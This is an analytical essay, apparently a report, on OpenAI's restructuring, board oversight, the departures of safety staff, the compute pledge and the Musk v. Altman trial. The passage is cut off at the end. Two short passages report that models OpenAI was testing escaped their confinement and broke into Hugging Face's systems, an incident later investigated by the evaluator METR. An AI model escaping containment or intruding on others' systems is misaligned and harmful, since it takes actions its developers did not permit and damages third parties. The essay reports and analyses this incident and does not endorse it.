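Under its memorandum with California, the Foundation must give the state 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a reduction in the Foundation's own Class N rights. Delaware obtained a similar promise. The notice gives an attorney general time to hire experts at the Foundation's expense and, if necessary, go to court, but no veto. Senior company staff must be available to meet California's officials every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee must be available twice a year. The company must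 also report publicly on its mission at least once a year. Neither side can end the memorandum alone.

### What the nonprofit gave up

The table compares the old structure with the plan that OpenAI dropped and the one it adopted.

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nonprofit's control** | Runs the company | None beyond a minority stockholder's vote | Appoints the directors and can block releases on safety grounds |
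| **Mission ahead of profit** | In all decisions | In none | In safety and security decisions |
| **Limit on investors' returns** | Yes, set for each investor | None | None |
| **Nonprofit's financial claim** | About 2%, by press reports, plus everything above the caps | About $30 billion, by press reports | 26%, then worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
| **AGI** | Reserved for the nonprofit to govern | Not reserved | Not reserved |

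Whether the Foundation is better off financially after the restructuring depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old caps would have let investors and employees take $1 trillion in total, ignoring the nonprofit's small ordinary stake. If the company eventually produced $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps, but would receive $130 billion from a 26% stake. The two arrangements pay the same at about $1.35 trillion. If the company produced $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the caps, but would receive $2.6 trillion from the 26% stake. The restructuring therefore gives the nonprofit more if OpenAI is moderately successful and less if it is extremely successful, which is the outcome the caps were designed for.

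Two unknowns could change this picture. The first is whether the caps were due to rise by 20% a year. If they were, the $1 trillion limit would have passed $15 trillion after fifteen years, and the nonprofit would have received nothing even in the $10 trillion case. The second is the value of the Foundation's warrant, a right to more shares if the company's share price is more than ten times higher after fifteen years. OpenAI describes the possible gain as "significant additional equity" but has not published the terms. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant rewards speed when caution might serve the public better. This concern seems modest if OpenAI's description is right, because the payout depends on the share price at the end of the period, not on how early it rises.

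The nonprofit has lost its claim on AGI. Under the old agreement, Microsoft's rights stopped at AGI, so OpenAI could have chosen not to sell it. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft can commercialise OpenAI's technology, including AGI, until 2032. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would end when AGI was verified or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and any rights to OpenAI's consumer hardware, while OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

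Whitmer calls this a "poignant loss", and the critics are right about it. Neither attorney general got the nonprofit's claim back. The Foundation can still delay an AGI system on safety grounds, but if the system is safe enough to release, the company may sell it like any other product.

OpenAI defends the arrangement by saying that it gives the nonprofit money while the money can still make a difference. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, writes that the Foundation now has a direct path to major resources "before AGI arrives", starting with a $25 billion commitment to health and protecting society from AI's risks. Under the caps, the Foundation might have waited decades for its share.

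### The first year: two boards and nearly the same people

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation had eight directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI said the overlap would let the mission and commercial success "advance together" and avoid "fragmented governance". This makes some sense, because a separate nonprofit board could easily be too poorly informed to act. But directors in both roles owe duties to the public at the Foundation and must also balance stockholders' interests at the company. If they come to think mainly as company directors, the Foundation's power to appoint and remove the company's board would do little to constrain it.

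In July 2026 OpenAI added two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. According to Not For Private Gain, the two men run companies that are prominent enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website. In September OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked there until 2021, to the Foundation's board only.

Christiano's appointment met Delaware's condition that at least two Foundation directors stay off the company's board. California's version refers to "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit), and Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed it. On a strict reading, one of the existing directors should have left the company's board, but even the campaigners who criticise OpenAI's compliance treat the condition as met. Appointing him instead had a practical effect, because the number of people on both boards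 rose from seven to nine. If the Foundation's eleven directors decide by simple majority, Kolter and Christiano need the votes of four of those nine to remove anyone from the company's board.

The strongest evidence that the new powers work is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model, that it had caused other delays by asking for more information, and that the company had not pushed back. Delays cost money, so this counts towards the conduct test. But Kolter's published remarks do not include the dates, the models or the length of the delays. The committee already had its powers in September 2024, so the delays may predate the settlement.

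In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their confinement and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee its investigation. Not For Private Gain found no public information on whether the committee had known about earlier warning signs or taken any part in the decisions that led to the incident. The group rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the duty to put the mission first on safety. The concern is fair, but the public evidence doesn't settle it, because a safety failure can result from bad judgement as well as from attention to profit.

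The Foundation also seems to have few people to help it oversee the company. By September 2026 it had hired staff for its grant programmes but had no chief executive and no publicly known staff for its safety committee. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". That description fits the Foundation's hiring but is hard to reconcile with an agreement that makes its committee the final check on safety.

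### The campaigners' report card

The *OpenAI Report Card*, which campaigners published a year after the settlement, concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. For the boards, that judgement is reasonable, and the count of two separate directors out of eleven is correct. The underlying documents support some of the report's other claims less well.

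It says, for example, that OpenAI removed safety from its nonprofit mission, citing Fortune (2026) on a wording change in OpenAI's tax return. The memorandum, however, ties the mission to the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. The 2020 certificate, which the 80,000 Hours interviewer reads out, allows the nonprofit to support efforts to "safely develop and distribute" AGI. This wording permits such support without requiring it, but a director could cite it to argue that AGI's benefits must arrive safely.

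The memorandum requires the company to supply, free of charge, the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement between them. The campaigners also misreport this as a requirement that the Foundation staff its safety committee properly. If the committee lacks staff, the Foundation may never have asked for any. The report card's summary also lists four safety teams as dissolved since the restructuring, but its fuller account dates the closures across roughly two years, and OpenAI closed at least one of the teams in 2024.

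The campaigners' material on conflicts of interest is more troubling. Citing documents from the Musk trial, they report that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the settlement, while Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo personally held shares in Cerebras. D'Angelo also sat on the four-member safety committee. The memorandum requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but it lets the company's board decide whether an outside interest could compromise a director's judgement. The protection therefore depends on directors' assessments of one another, though shares in a supplier would not necessarily affect a director's vote on a model's safety.

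OpenAI could answer many of these questions in its first annual report on the mission. It had not published the report by September 2026, when Not For Private Gain asked it to disclose the committee's actions and resources.

### The Foundation's money and the planned listing

At the end of 2025, the Foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). About $140 billion of this was stock, and the rest was rights to further shares. The Foundation gave away about $41 million that year, most of it before the restructuring. In March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. That minimum would be less than 1% of its wealth, while a private foundation must normally pay out about 5%.

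This wealth gives the Foundation a financial reason not to use its oversight powers. If the committee halted a major release and the share price fell by 5%, the Foundation's stock would lose about $7 billion in value. The directors don't own that money, but they would be giving up future grants for medical research to prevent a harm that might never happen. The Foundation could reduce this conflict by selling shares and investing the proceeds elsewhere, since it needs only its Class N stock to keep control.

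A stock-market listing would make shares easier to sell. Altman called a listing "the most likely path" on the day the restructuring closed (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025), and by July 2026 OpenAI had filed initial paperwork. Bracy and Aguilar write that OpenAI would be the first charity of its kind to take a company it controls public, at a valuation that could reach $1 trillion. They want the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, to pause the listing or attach conditions to it until OpenAI fully discloses how the nonprofit's powers could affect investors.

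A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control. The Class N rights last as long as the Foundation holds the stock, and the Foundation would have to approve most new kinds of stock that vote on directors. But selling new shares would dilute its 26% stake. If that stake fell to 20%, the other stockholders would need about 83% of their votes to remove a director against the Foundation's wishes, down from 90%. Full disclosure might help the mission, because investors who had read that directors must ignore investors' interests when making safety decisions could hardly complain when the directors did so.

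### Do the safeguards respond to the right events?

Most of the settlement's protections apply when specific events occur, such as a proposed sale, a charter amendment or a model release. In *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, whose abstract appears on LexBlog, Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA argues that these are the wrong triggers because the greatest dangers are steady commercial pressure that never reaches a formal checkpoint, government demands that no private company can resist, and executives who act without consulting the board.

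If OpenAI cut testing from eight weeks to six, then four, then two over successive models because rivals were about to launch, it would owe the attorneys general no notice, since neither its mission nor its directors' powers would have changed. Each model would reach the safety committee with complete paperwork. The committee could object to the shorter tests, but no single release would require it to address the trend. The committee's power to halt releases also could not have helped in the Hugging Face incident, which happened during testing. Only its broader duty to oversee how OpenAI develops its models could have helped.

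Goldblatt also argues that OpenAI has used the PBC form backwards. Delaware designed it for businesses that want to add a public purpose, and it protects directors who sacrifice some profit. OpenAI started with the public purpose, so the same protection now covers directors who sacrifice some of the mission. Delaware law also lets a company excuse its directors from paying damages for careless decisions. And because the mission is so broad, a court has no clear standard for judging whether directors struck a poor balance. These points are persuasive for ordinary business decisions but apply less to safety and security, where OpenAI's directors are not allowed to balance the mission against other interests.

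Goldblatt's test case is the US Defense Department's confrontation with Anthropic in February 2026. Anthropic resisted the government's demands at great commercial risk, while OpenAI, which has the more elaborate structure, did not visibly resist. Goldblatt concludes that the leaders' conviction, not corporate form, explains the difference. One episode involving two companies is too little evidence for that conclusion. OpenAI's directors may have believed that cooperation served the mission, and it is not publicly known whether the safety committee reviewed OpenAI's Pentagon contract.

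The regular meetings with California's officials partly answer Goldblatt, because they happen whether or not anything has gone wrong. An official who asked every quarter how long OpenAI had tested its latest models would notice the fall in testing time from eight weeks to two. Nothing about the meetings is public, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials ask this question.

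## What happened to OpenAI's commitments when founders and directors left?

Eight of the eleven founders whom OpenAI named in December 2015 had left by the end of August 2024. The announcement listed Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs, Ilya Sutskever as research director and Greg Brockman as chief technology officer. It also named seven researchers and engineers: Trevor Blackwell, Vicki Cheung, Andrej Karpathy, Durk Kingma, John Schulman, Pamela Vagata and Wojciech Zaremba, who still worked at OpenAI in 2025. In late 2026 Altman is chief executive, and Brockman, now president, has taken over most day-to-day operations as other executives have left, according to *OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman, pre-IPO* (Parekh, 2026).

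Two of the people who made OpenAI's original promises still run the company, and one of them co-wrote the announcement. New leadership at the top therefore cannot explain any drift from those promises. But many of the people who left had been in a position to object to it.

### Who left, and the reasons they gave

Musk left in February 2018, citing a conflict with his role at Tesla, which was developing its own AI (Legum, 2026, *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*). Emails that OpenAI published in 2024 suggest he also left because his co-founders had not agreed to give him control of a planned for-profit company or to merge OpenAI with Tesla. He had given about $38 million, so OpenAI lost a major donor a year before it turned to investors.

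Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in late 2020 and early 2021. None was among the eleven named in 2015, but they included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, and others who had led its work on GPT-3 and on safety. OpenAI said at the time that their new project would probably focus less on products and more on research. Amodei has since denied that he left because of Microsoft's investment. He has said it was more productive to pursue his own vision with people he trusted than to argue with someone else's.

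Another four senior people left in 2024, giving different public reasons. Sutskever, by then chief scientist, wrote in May that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was both safe and beneficial. He then founded Safe Superintelligence. Jan Leike, who led a safety team with him, resigned the same week and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", a line quoted in TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Leike went to Anthropic. Schulman followed him there in August, saying that he wanted to concentrate on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, and that OpenAI's leaders had supported such research. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, left in September, saying she wanted time for her own exploration, and later started Thinking Machines Lab.

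Sutskever's farewell message seems to conflict with his May 2026 testimony at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, where he testified that the way Altman behaved did not help with any "grand goal", and he counted building AGI safely as one (The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026)). Both statements could be sincere, since the testimony concerned the period before November 2023. But departing staff had reasons to be polite, since many held OpenAI equity and, under the company's exit agreements until May 2024, risked losing it if they criticised OpenAI.

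### November 2023

Before he left, Sutskever tried to remove Altman. On the morning of 17 November 2023, the nonprofit had six directors: Sutskever; Altman; Brockman, who chaired the board; Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive; Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

On paper, OpenAI's six board members had about as much power as a board can have. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) explains that they chose their own successors, fully controlled the company and apparently had no obligation except to the mission. OpenAI had told investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

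- 17 November: On a midday video call without Brockman, the board told Altman that it was dismissing him as chief executive and director. It announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and made Murati interim chief executive. Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft had only a few minutes' warning.
- 18 and 19 November: Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's senior managers pressed for Altman's return. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die. One director replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". The board then replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of Twitch, and Microsoft announced that Altman, Brockman and colleagues would join it to lead a new research team.
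- 20 November: About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying that they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever both signed it.
- 22 November: The board gave in. Altman returned as chief executive, every director except D'Angelo agreed to go, and two new directors joined him. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

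The board's statement about candour left its reasons unclear to outsiders, but the trial provided some detail. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but "a pattern of behavior", and that the process began when Sutskever came to her with his concerns (Newsday). Sutskever had spent about a year gathering evidence, filling a 52-page document, and had discussed Altman's removal with Murati "for a long time".

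Murati complained that Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). She also testified that he had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, *OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff About Sam Altman*, 2026). Altman told the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

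If Murati is right about the safety review, her account matters more for the founding commitments than anything else in the testimony. A chief executive who can talk colleagues out of a safety check can weaken a promise without changing its wording or anyone's legal powers. Murati runs a competing company, so her account should be treated with some caution. Sutskever is harder to dismiss as a rival with a grudge, because he still has a financial stake in OpenAI and his testimony could only have hurt that stake.

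### Why the board's power failed

OpenAI's board had the power to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, but it couldn't make employees stay, and about 700 of them signed a letter threatening to leave. Many also had a lot of money at stake, because the dismissal threatened a planned sale of staff shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. For example, an engineer might have expected to sell $2 million worth of shares that winter. With little explanation from the board and a job on offer at Microsoft, that engineer could sign the letter without rejecting OpenAI's mission, and might even have believed that Altman was the best person to carry it out.

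Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff also changed what the board could achieve by holding firm, because the threat of closing a company helps protect its mission only if the staff and computers can't move elsewhere. The director who was prepared to see OpenAI destroyed may have assumed that its work would stop. With Microsoft's offer in place, much of the work would have continued at an ordinary company with no Charter, no cap on profits and no nonprofit board.

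Fried and Reiter argue that the directors endangered investors and got the opposite of what they wanted, because Altman stayed while most of the board and many safety-minded researchers left. Fried made the same case in an interview with Gioino, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (2026), and added that all the directors who cared about safety were gone. That is an overstatement, because D'Angelo backed Altman's dismissal, kept his seat and now serves on the Safety and Security Committee. It is also unclear how many of the later departures the dismissal caused. Sutskever had already been unhappy with Altman for a year before it and might have left anyway.

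The directors also handled the dismissal badly. They had Sutskever's 52 pages but showed staff and investors almost nothing. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he "never got clarity" about the lack of candour and called the episode "amateur city", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. If the board had set out its evidence on the first day, it might have kept enough staff to hold out, though investors would still have backed Altman. I expect any later board to find it harder to dismiss a chief executive, because its members will know how this attempt ended.

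Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that he had worried about the company's culture before the dismissal, and that the removal of three safety-focused directors deepened his worries. He described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said the communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was fit to publish.

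### The pledge of 20% of computing power

In July 2023, four months before the dismissal, OpenAI made its most measurable safety promise. It announced the Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem.

The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it was a fifth of a fixed amount, the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that amount was 100 units, OpenAI had promised the team 20 units over four years, or 5 a year if spread evenly. If OpenAI then used 500 units in 2026, the team's 5 would be 1% of that year's total.

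Even so, the team never came close to getting 20%, according to people familiar with it cited by Fortune in May 2024. They said managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Leike wrote when he left that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI had published no schedule, so it could still have caught up by July 2027. But it dissolved the team ten months into the four years, after both leaders had resigned.

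OpenAI said that it would integrate the work across its research, and put Schulman in charge of alignment, but he left in August. That month Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources "to safety efforts across the entire company". He presented this as the promise made the previous July, but the two differ. "Safety efforts" can include checking a chatbot for offensive answers, which OpenAI would have to do anyway to sell it to businesses. Outsiders have no published figures to check either promise against.

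If Fortune's sources were right, OpenAI was already failing to deliver the promised chips while Sutskever and Leike ran the team. Sutskever could not get them even though he was a co-founder, had a public pledge to cite, and was a director for the first four months. This suggests that the departures did not cause the promise to fail, but they mattered because they removed the people best placed to keep asking.

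### What became of the other safety teams

Superalignment was the first of several safety teams that OpenAI closed or reorganized. The table draws mainly on TNW, including *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), and Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

| Team | Its work | What happened | OpenAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling AI smarter than people | OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024 after its leaders resigned | The work would continue across research |
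| AGI Readiness | Advising on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | It closed in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned | OpenAI supported Brundage's wish to do policy research outside the industry |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting the company's mission | OpenAI disbanded it by February 2026 and moved its seven staff to other teams | A routine reorganisation |
| Safety Systems | Alignment and testing of models | OpenAI merged safety and research under one executive in July 2026, and the team's head, Johannes Heidecke, left | Safety staff would have an earlier role in decisions |
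| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks | The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded it at the end of July 2026 | OpenAI denies disbanding it |

Some of these changes are more serious than others. Platformer describes Mission Alignment as a team of seven that existed to promote the mission, though TNW calls it the successor to Superalignment. By closing it, OpenAI lost some internal advocates and probably little technical research. Altman had announced the team on the day Murati said she was leaving, so it may partly have been a way to reassure people.

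The merger of July 2026 is more important. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, and so had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before" (WIRED). He wanted safety staff to help shape models and launches from an early stage. This is sensible, because a team that first sees a model two weeks before launch can do little except object. Critics reply that safety staff who report to a research executive have less independence and less leverage to delay a product. The same vice president, Mia Glaese, is now responsible for both the researchers who may want to launch sooner and the testers who may want more time.

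The dispute over Preparedness is partly about what counts as disbanding a team. OpenAI told TNW that it still had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for self-improving AI, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times had described much the same division of work and concluded that the team no longer existed. OpenAI may have lost a single team that looks at all the dangers together. The former head of Preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, now studies the implications of self-improving AI.

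OpenAI did show restraint afterwards. In early August 2026 it slowed the development of its next model after finding that the model's hacking abilities reached a threshold OpenAI itself classed as critical. It has not said who made the decision. A delay just before a planned stock-market listing is costly, so this is better evidence about OpenAI's conduct than its organisation chart. The delay also makes it hard to argue that OpenAI's ability to act on safety disappeared with the teams.

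### Did the values leave, move or change?

One explanation is that OpenAI lost its founding values when the people who held them most strongly left. Leike's resignation, Kokotajlo's account and the lapse of the Superalignment pledge support this. But OpenAI kept hiring people who cared about safety, and some of them were still pressing the company to keep its promises in autumn 2026.

In early October OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) reports both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, an independent evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate its models'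 attack on Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI possible to monitor. In their letter, the researchers said that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. The three urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

OpenAI has not published what information the researchers shared, so outsiders can't judge whether the firings were fair. A company can have good reasons to protect its secrets, even from an evaluator. But the effect on colleagues doesn't depend much on who was right. Safety researchers who need to tell METR something awkward will now think first about what happened to these three.

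Another possibility is that the values survived by moving to new companies. Anthropic is the obvious example, and people have kept joining it from OpenAI, recently including Andrea Vallone, who led research on how ChatGPT responds to users in mental distress (TechBriefly (2026)). But Schulman left Anthropic for Murati's company after about six months, and Fortune (2026) reported that two of her co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Gioino points out that neither Murati nor Sutskever gave their new companies mission guardians with power over investors, although both had seen at first hand why such guardians might matter. OpenAI's promises don't bind the companies that its former staff join or found, and each new company adds a competitor to the race that the Charter warned against.

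It is also possible that the people who stayed kept the same values but judged the situation differently. Two witnesses at the trial disagreed in this way. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AGI readiness, testified that the mission would be hard to achieve without safety work, but that the computing power for commercial products was "not necessarily needed" for it (The Mendocino Voice (2026)). Sutskever, whose concern for safety is hardly in doubt, told the same court: "If there's no funding, there is no big computer." Someone who shares his view can raise billions from investors and sincerely believe that this serves humanity.

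I think a difference of judgement best explains OpenAI's largest choices, since Altman and Brockman were there for nearly all of them and had argued for more money since before the Charter. It explains the handling of smaller promises less well. It might explain why OpenAI gave the Superalignment team fewer chips, but not why Altman later described a looser pledge as the original one. It also wouldn't excuse telling a colleague that lawyers had approved something they had not, if Murati's account is correct.

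OpenAI's employees still have some of the power they used to bring Altman back in 2023. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal Slack messages to describe staff prevailing over Brockman. Employees can evidently use their power against OpenAI's leaders too. Whether this protects the founding commitments depends on how many employees still care about them, and the leaders control hiring and firing.

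## Can anyone enforce a founding promise in court?

*Musk v. Altman*, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026, is the most direct attempt so far to hold an AI developer to its founding commitments in court. Elon Musk, who had left OpenAI long before, sued because he believed it had betrayed its purpose. He lost because he had sued too late, and the court never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises.

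### Musk's case and OpenAI's defences

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. He argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use property for a particular charitable purpose. He said he gave the money on two conditions, that OpenAI be open source and that it remain a nonprofit (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*). He claimed that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman breached this trust and unjustly enriched themselves by moving the nonprofit's staff and intellectual property into a for-profit company. He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach.

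Musk wanted up to $150 billion paid to OpenAI's nonprofit, not to himself. He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and to undo the for-profit structure.

The evidence that Musk's gifts came with conditions was suggestive but not conclusive. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) describes messages from 2015 in which Altman asked for $30 million over five years. Musk replied that governance was "critical" and that he didn't want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Weeks later, Altman wrote that he planned a "pure play" nonprofit. Latsonas's *The Punctilio of Humanity* (2026) quotes Altman telling an interviewer two years later that "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". These are strong statements of intention, but a court would still have had to decide whether they were binding.

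OpenAI denied promising to stay a nonprofit forever. In a court filing before the trial, OpenAI (2025) argued that Musk had no charitable trust to enforce and that he lacked standing, the legal right to bring the claim. At trial, its lawyers added that Musk had supported a for-profit company when he expected to control it, and that he was now trying to damage a competitor. They also pointed out that the nonprofit's stake in the company was worth roughly $200 billion. The value of that stake is a good answer to the charge that someone looted the charity, but it does less to answer the charge that OpenAI changed the charity's purpose.

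Standing is a serious obstacle for donors, who generally cannot sue over how a charity uses a gift after giving it. In March 2025 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, was still unsure whether Musk had standing, according to commentary quoted in *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, a forum post. In January 2026 she let the charitable-trust claim go to trial. She called the evidence about the terms of his gifts unclear but rejected OpenAI's argument that he had lost standing by giving through an intermediary, Bloomberg Government reported. Her ruling should encourage donors who can show they attached specific conditions to a gift, though it does not mean they would win.

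### How the time limit decided the case

A statute of limitations sets a deadline for suing. According to FindLaw, the deadline was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The period starts when the person suing knows, or has good reason to know, about the alleged wrong. Musk filed his federal suit in August 2024, so his charitable trust claim was too late if the period started before August 2021, and his unjust enrichment claim was too late if it started before August 2022.

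Musk said that he realised what had happened only in late 2022, in connection with Microsoft's $10 billion investment. OpenAI offered evidence that he knew by 2021. The company had announced its capped-profit company in 2019, and Musk had argued with his co-founders about creating a for-profit company in 2017.

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that both claims were late. Their verdict was advisory, so the final decision was the judge's. She adopted the verdict the same day and dismissed the case, including the claim against Microsoft. According to Exlitem's *Jury rejects tech trust lawsuit over time limits*, the verdict form told jurors to skip the questions about wrongdoing once they had found a claim late. The jury therefore cleared OpenAI only of legal liability to Musk, although Law360 reported that the jury had "cleared" the company.

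The time limit for suing is harder on donors when a charity changes openly and slowly than when it hides the changes. Musk suggested the opposite in a post quoted by Taha (2026), in *Jury throws out Musk case against OpenAI*, complaining that the judge had granted "a free license to loot charities if you can keep the looting quiet". But if OpenAI had kept its changes secret, his time limit would have started later.

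Suppose Alder, the invented AI company, had begun as a charity, and a donor gave it $5 million on condition that it remain one. In year three, Alder creates a company that it fully controls. If the donor sues then, Alder can reply that the charity is still in charge. In year five, investors gain a say in the company's decisions, and in year eight the charity gives up control. If a court decides that the breach began in year three, the donor's time to sue ran out in year six, two years before the change became unmistakable. A court might treat the loss of control as a new breach, but the donor could not count on that.

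A victory for Musk would also have settled little about safety. The judge repeatedly stopped both sides from presenting evidence about safety and did not let the lawyers answer jurors' questions about it. She said a federal court might one day hold a trial about whether AI damages humanity, but "that is not this trial".

Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California (The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026)). No ruling had been reported by early December 2026. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact (Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)). Appeals courts rarely overturn factual findings supported by substantial evidence. Even a successful appeal would probably lead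 to more proceedings in the lower court, not to a finding that OpenAI broke its promise.

### Who can sue over what

Most people with an interest in a developer's promises have no way to enforce them.

| Who | What they can enforce | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Donor to a charity | Specific conditions attached to a gift | Proving the conditions and suing in time |
| State attorney general | The charity's duty to use its assets for its stated purpose | The official may settle or choose not to act |
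| Director of a charity | The charity's purpose, mainly by voting and in some states by suing | Other directors may disagree |
| Stockholder of a Delaware PBC | The directors' duty to balance profit with the public benefit | Owning enough stock and overcoming the legal protection for directors |
| Member of the public | Generally nothing | No standing, so they can only petition officials |

OpenAI's Charter declares a fiduciary duty to humanity, but a duty owed to everyone gives no individual a claim to enforce it. Latsonas contrasts this duty with the one in *Meinhard v. Salmon*, a New York case between two business partners. Salmon accepted a valuable new lease without telling Meinhard, who sued and won. Meinhard could enforce the duty because Salmon owed it to him in particular.

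Directors are in a better position because they have votes and see information that outsiders do not. California also allows directors of charities formed there to sue over a breach of charitable trust. But a director who believes a charity is abandoning its purpose may be in the minority, and suing colleagues is slow and expensive. None of the directors who left OpenAI's board in November 2023 filed such a lawsuit.

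Stockholders of a private Delaware PBC can sue only if they together own at least 2% of its shares. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion at the time of the trial, 2% was worth about $17 billion. Brockman, whose stake was worth about $30 billion, could meet the threshold alone, but an ordinary employee with $5 million in shares would need to join with other stockholders.

A campaign group with a few wealthy supporters could afford to meet the $2 million threshold that would apply once OpenAI was listed. But stockholders who sue on a company's behalf must normally have owned shares at the time of the disputed decision. Most stockholders bought their shares to make money, so they are more likely to object when directors sacrifice profit than when directors neglect the mission.

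### Why a charitable origin gave officials a hold over OpenAI

Because OpenAI began as a charity, state officials could enforce its purpose without being shareholders or donors. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, and the Delaware Department of Justice took OpenAI's beneficiaries to be "all of humanity". California's attorney general also supervises charitable assets in the state and has up to ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust. That is much longer than Musk had, so an official has more time to see where a gradual change is leading.

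This power helps explain why OpenAI abandoned its 2024 plan to end nonprofit control. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation irrevocably dedicated its property to charitable purposes. That property included control of a very valuable company, so the attorneys general could ask whether giving up control served those purposes and whether the charity was getting a fair price. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the proposal. Latsonas reports that the final agreement came after the attorneys general raised the possibility of blocking the restructuring.

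The attorneys general could influence the restructuring without winning a case. OpenAI had raised billions of dollars on the condition that it restructure, and a two-year court fight could have put that money at risk even if OpenAI eventually won. A lawsuit by a private donor such as Musk could also cause delay, but OpenAI could dispute his standing and call him a competitor, arguments it could not easily make against Jennings, Delaware's attorney general.

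Officials would have had much less power if OpenAI had started as an ordinary company with the same mission on its website. The company would have held no charitable property, so its owners could have changed its purpose without showing that the change served the public. Anthropic, which began as a for-profit company, has never had this kind of supervision. Latsonas writes that attorneys general oversee PBCs as well as nonprofits, but under Delaware's PBC law, only stockholders who meet the ownership threshold can sue over the directors' balancing duty.

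### The limits of relying on officials

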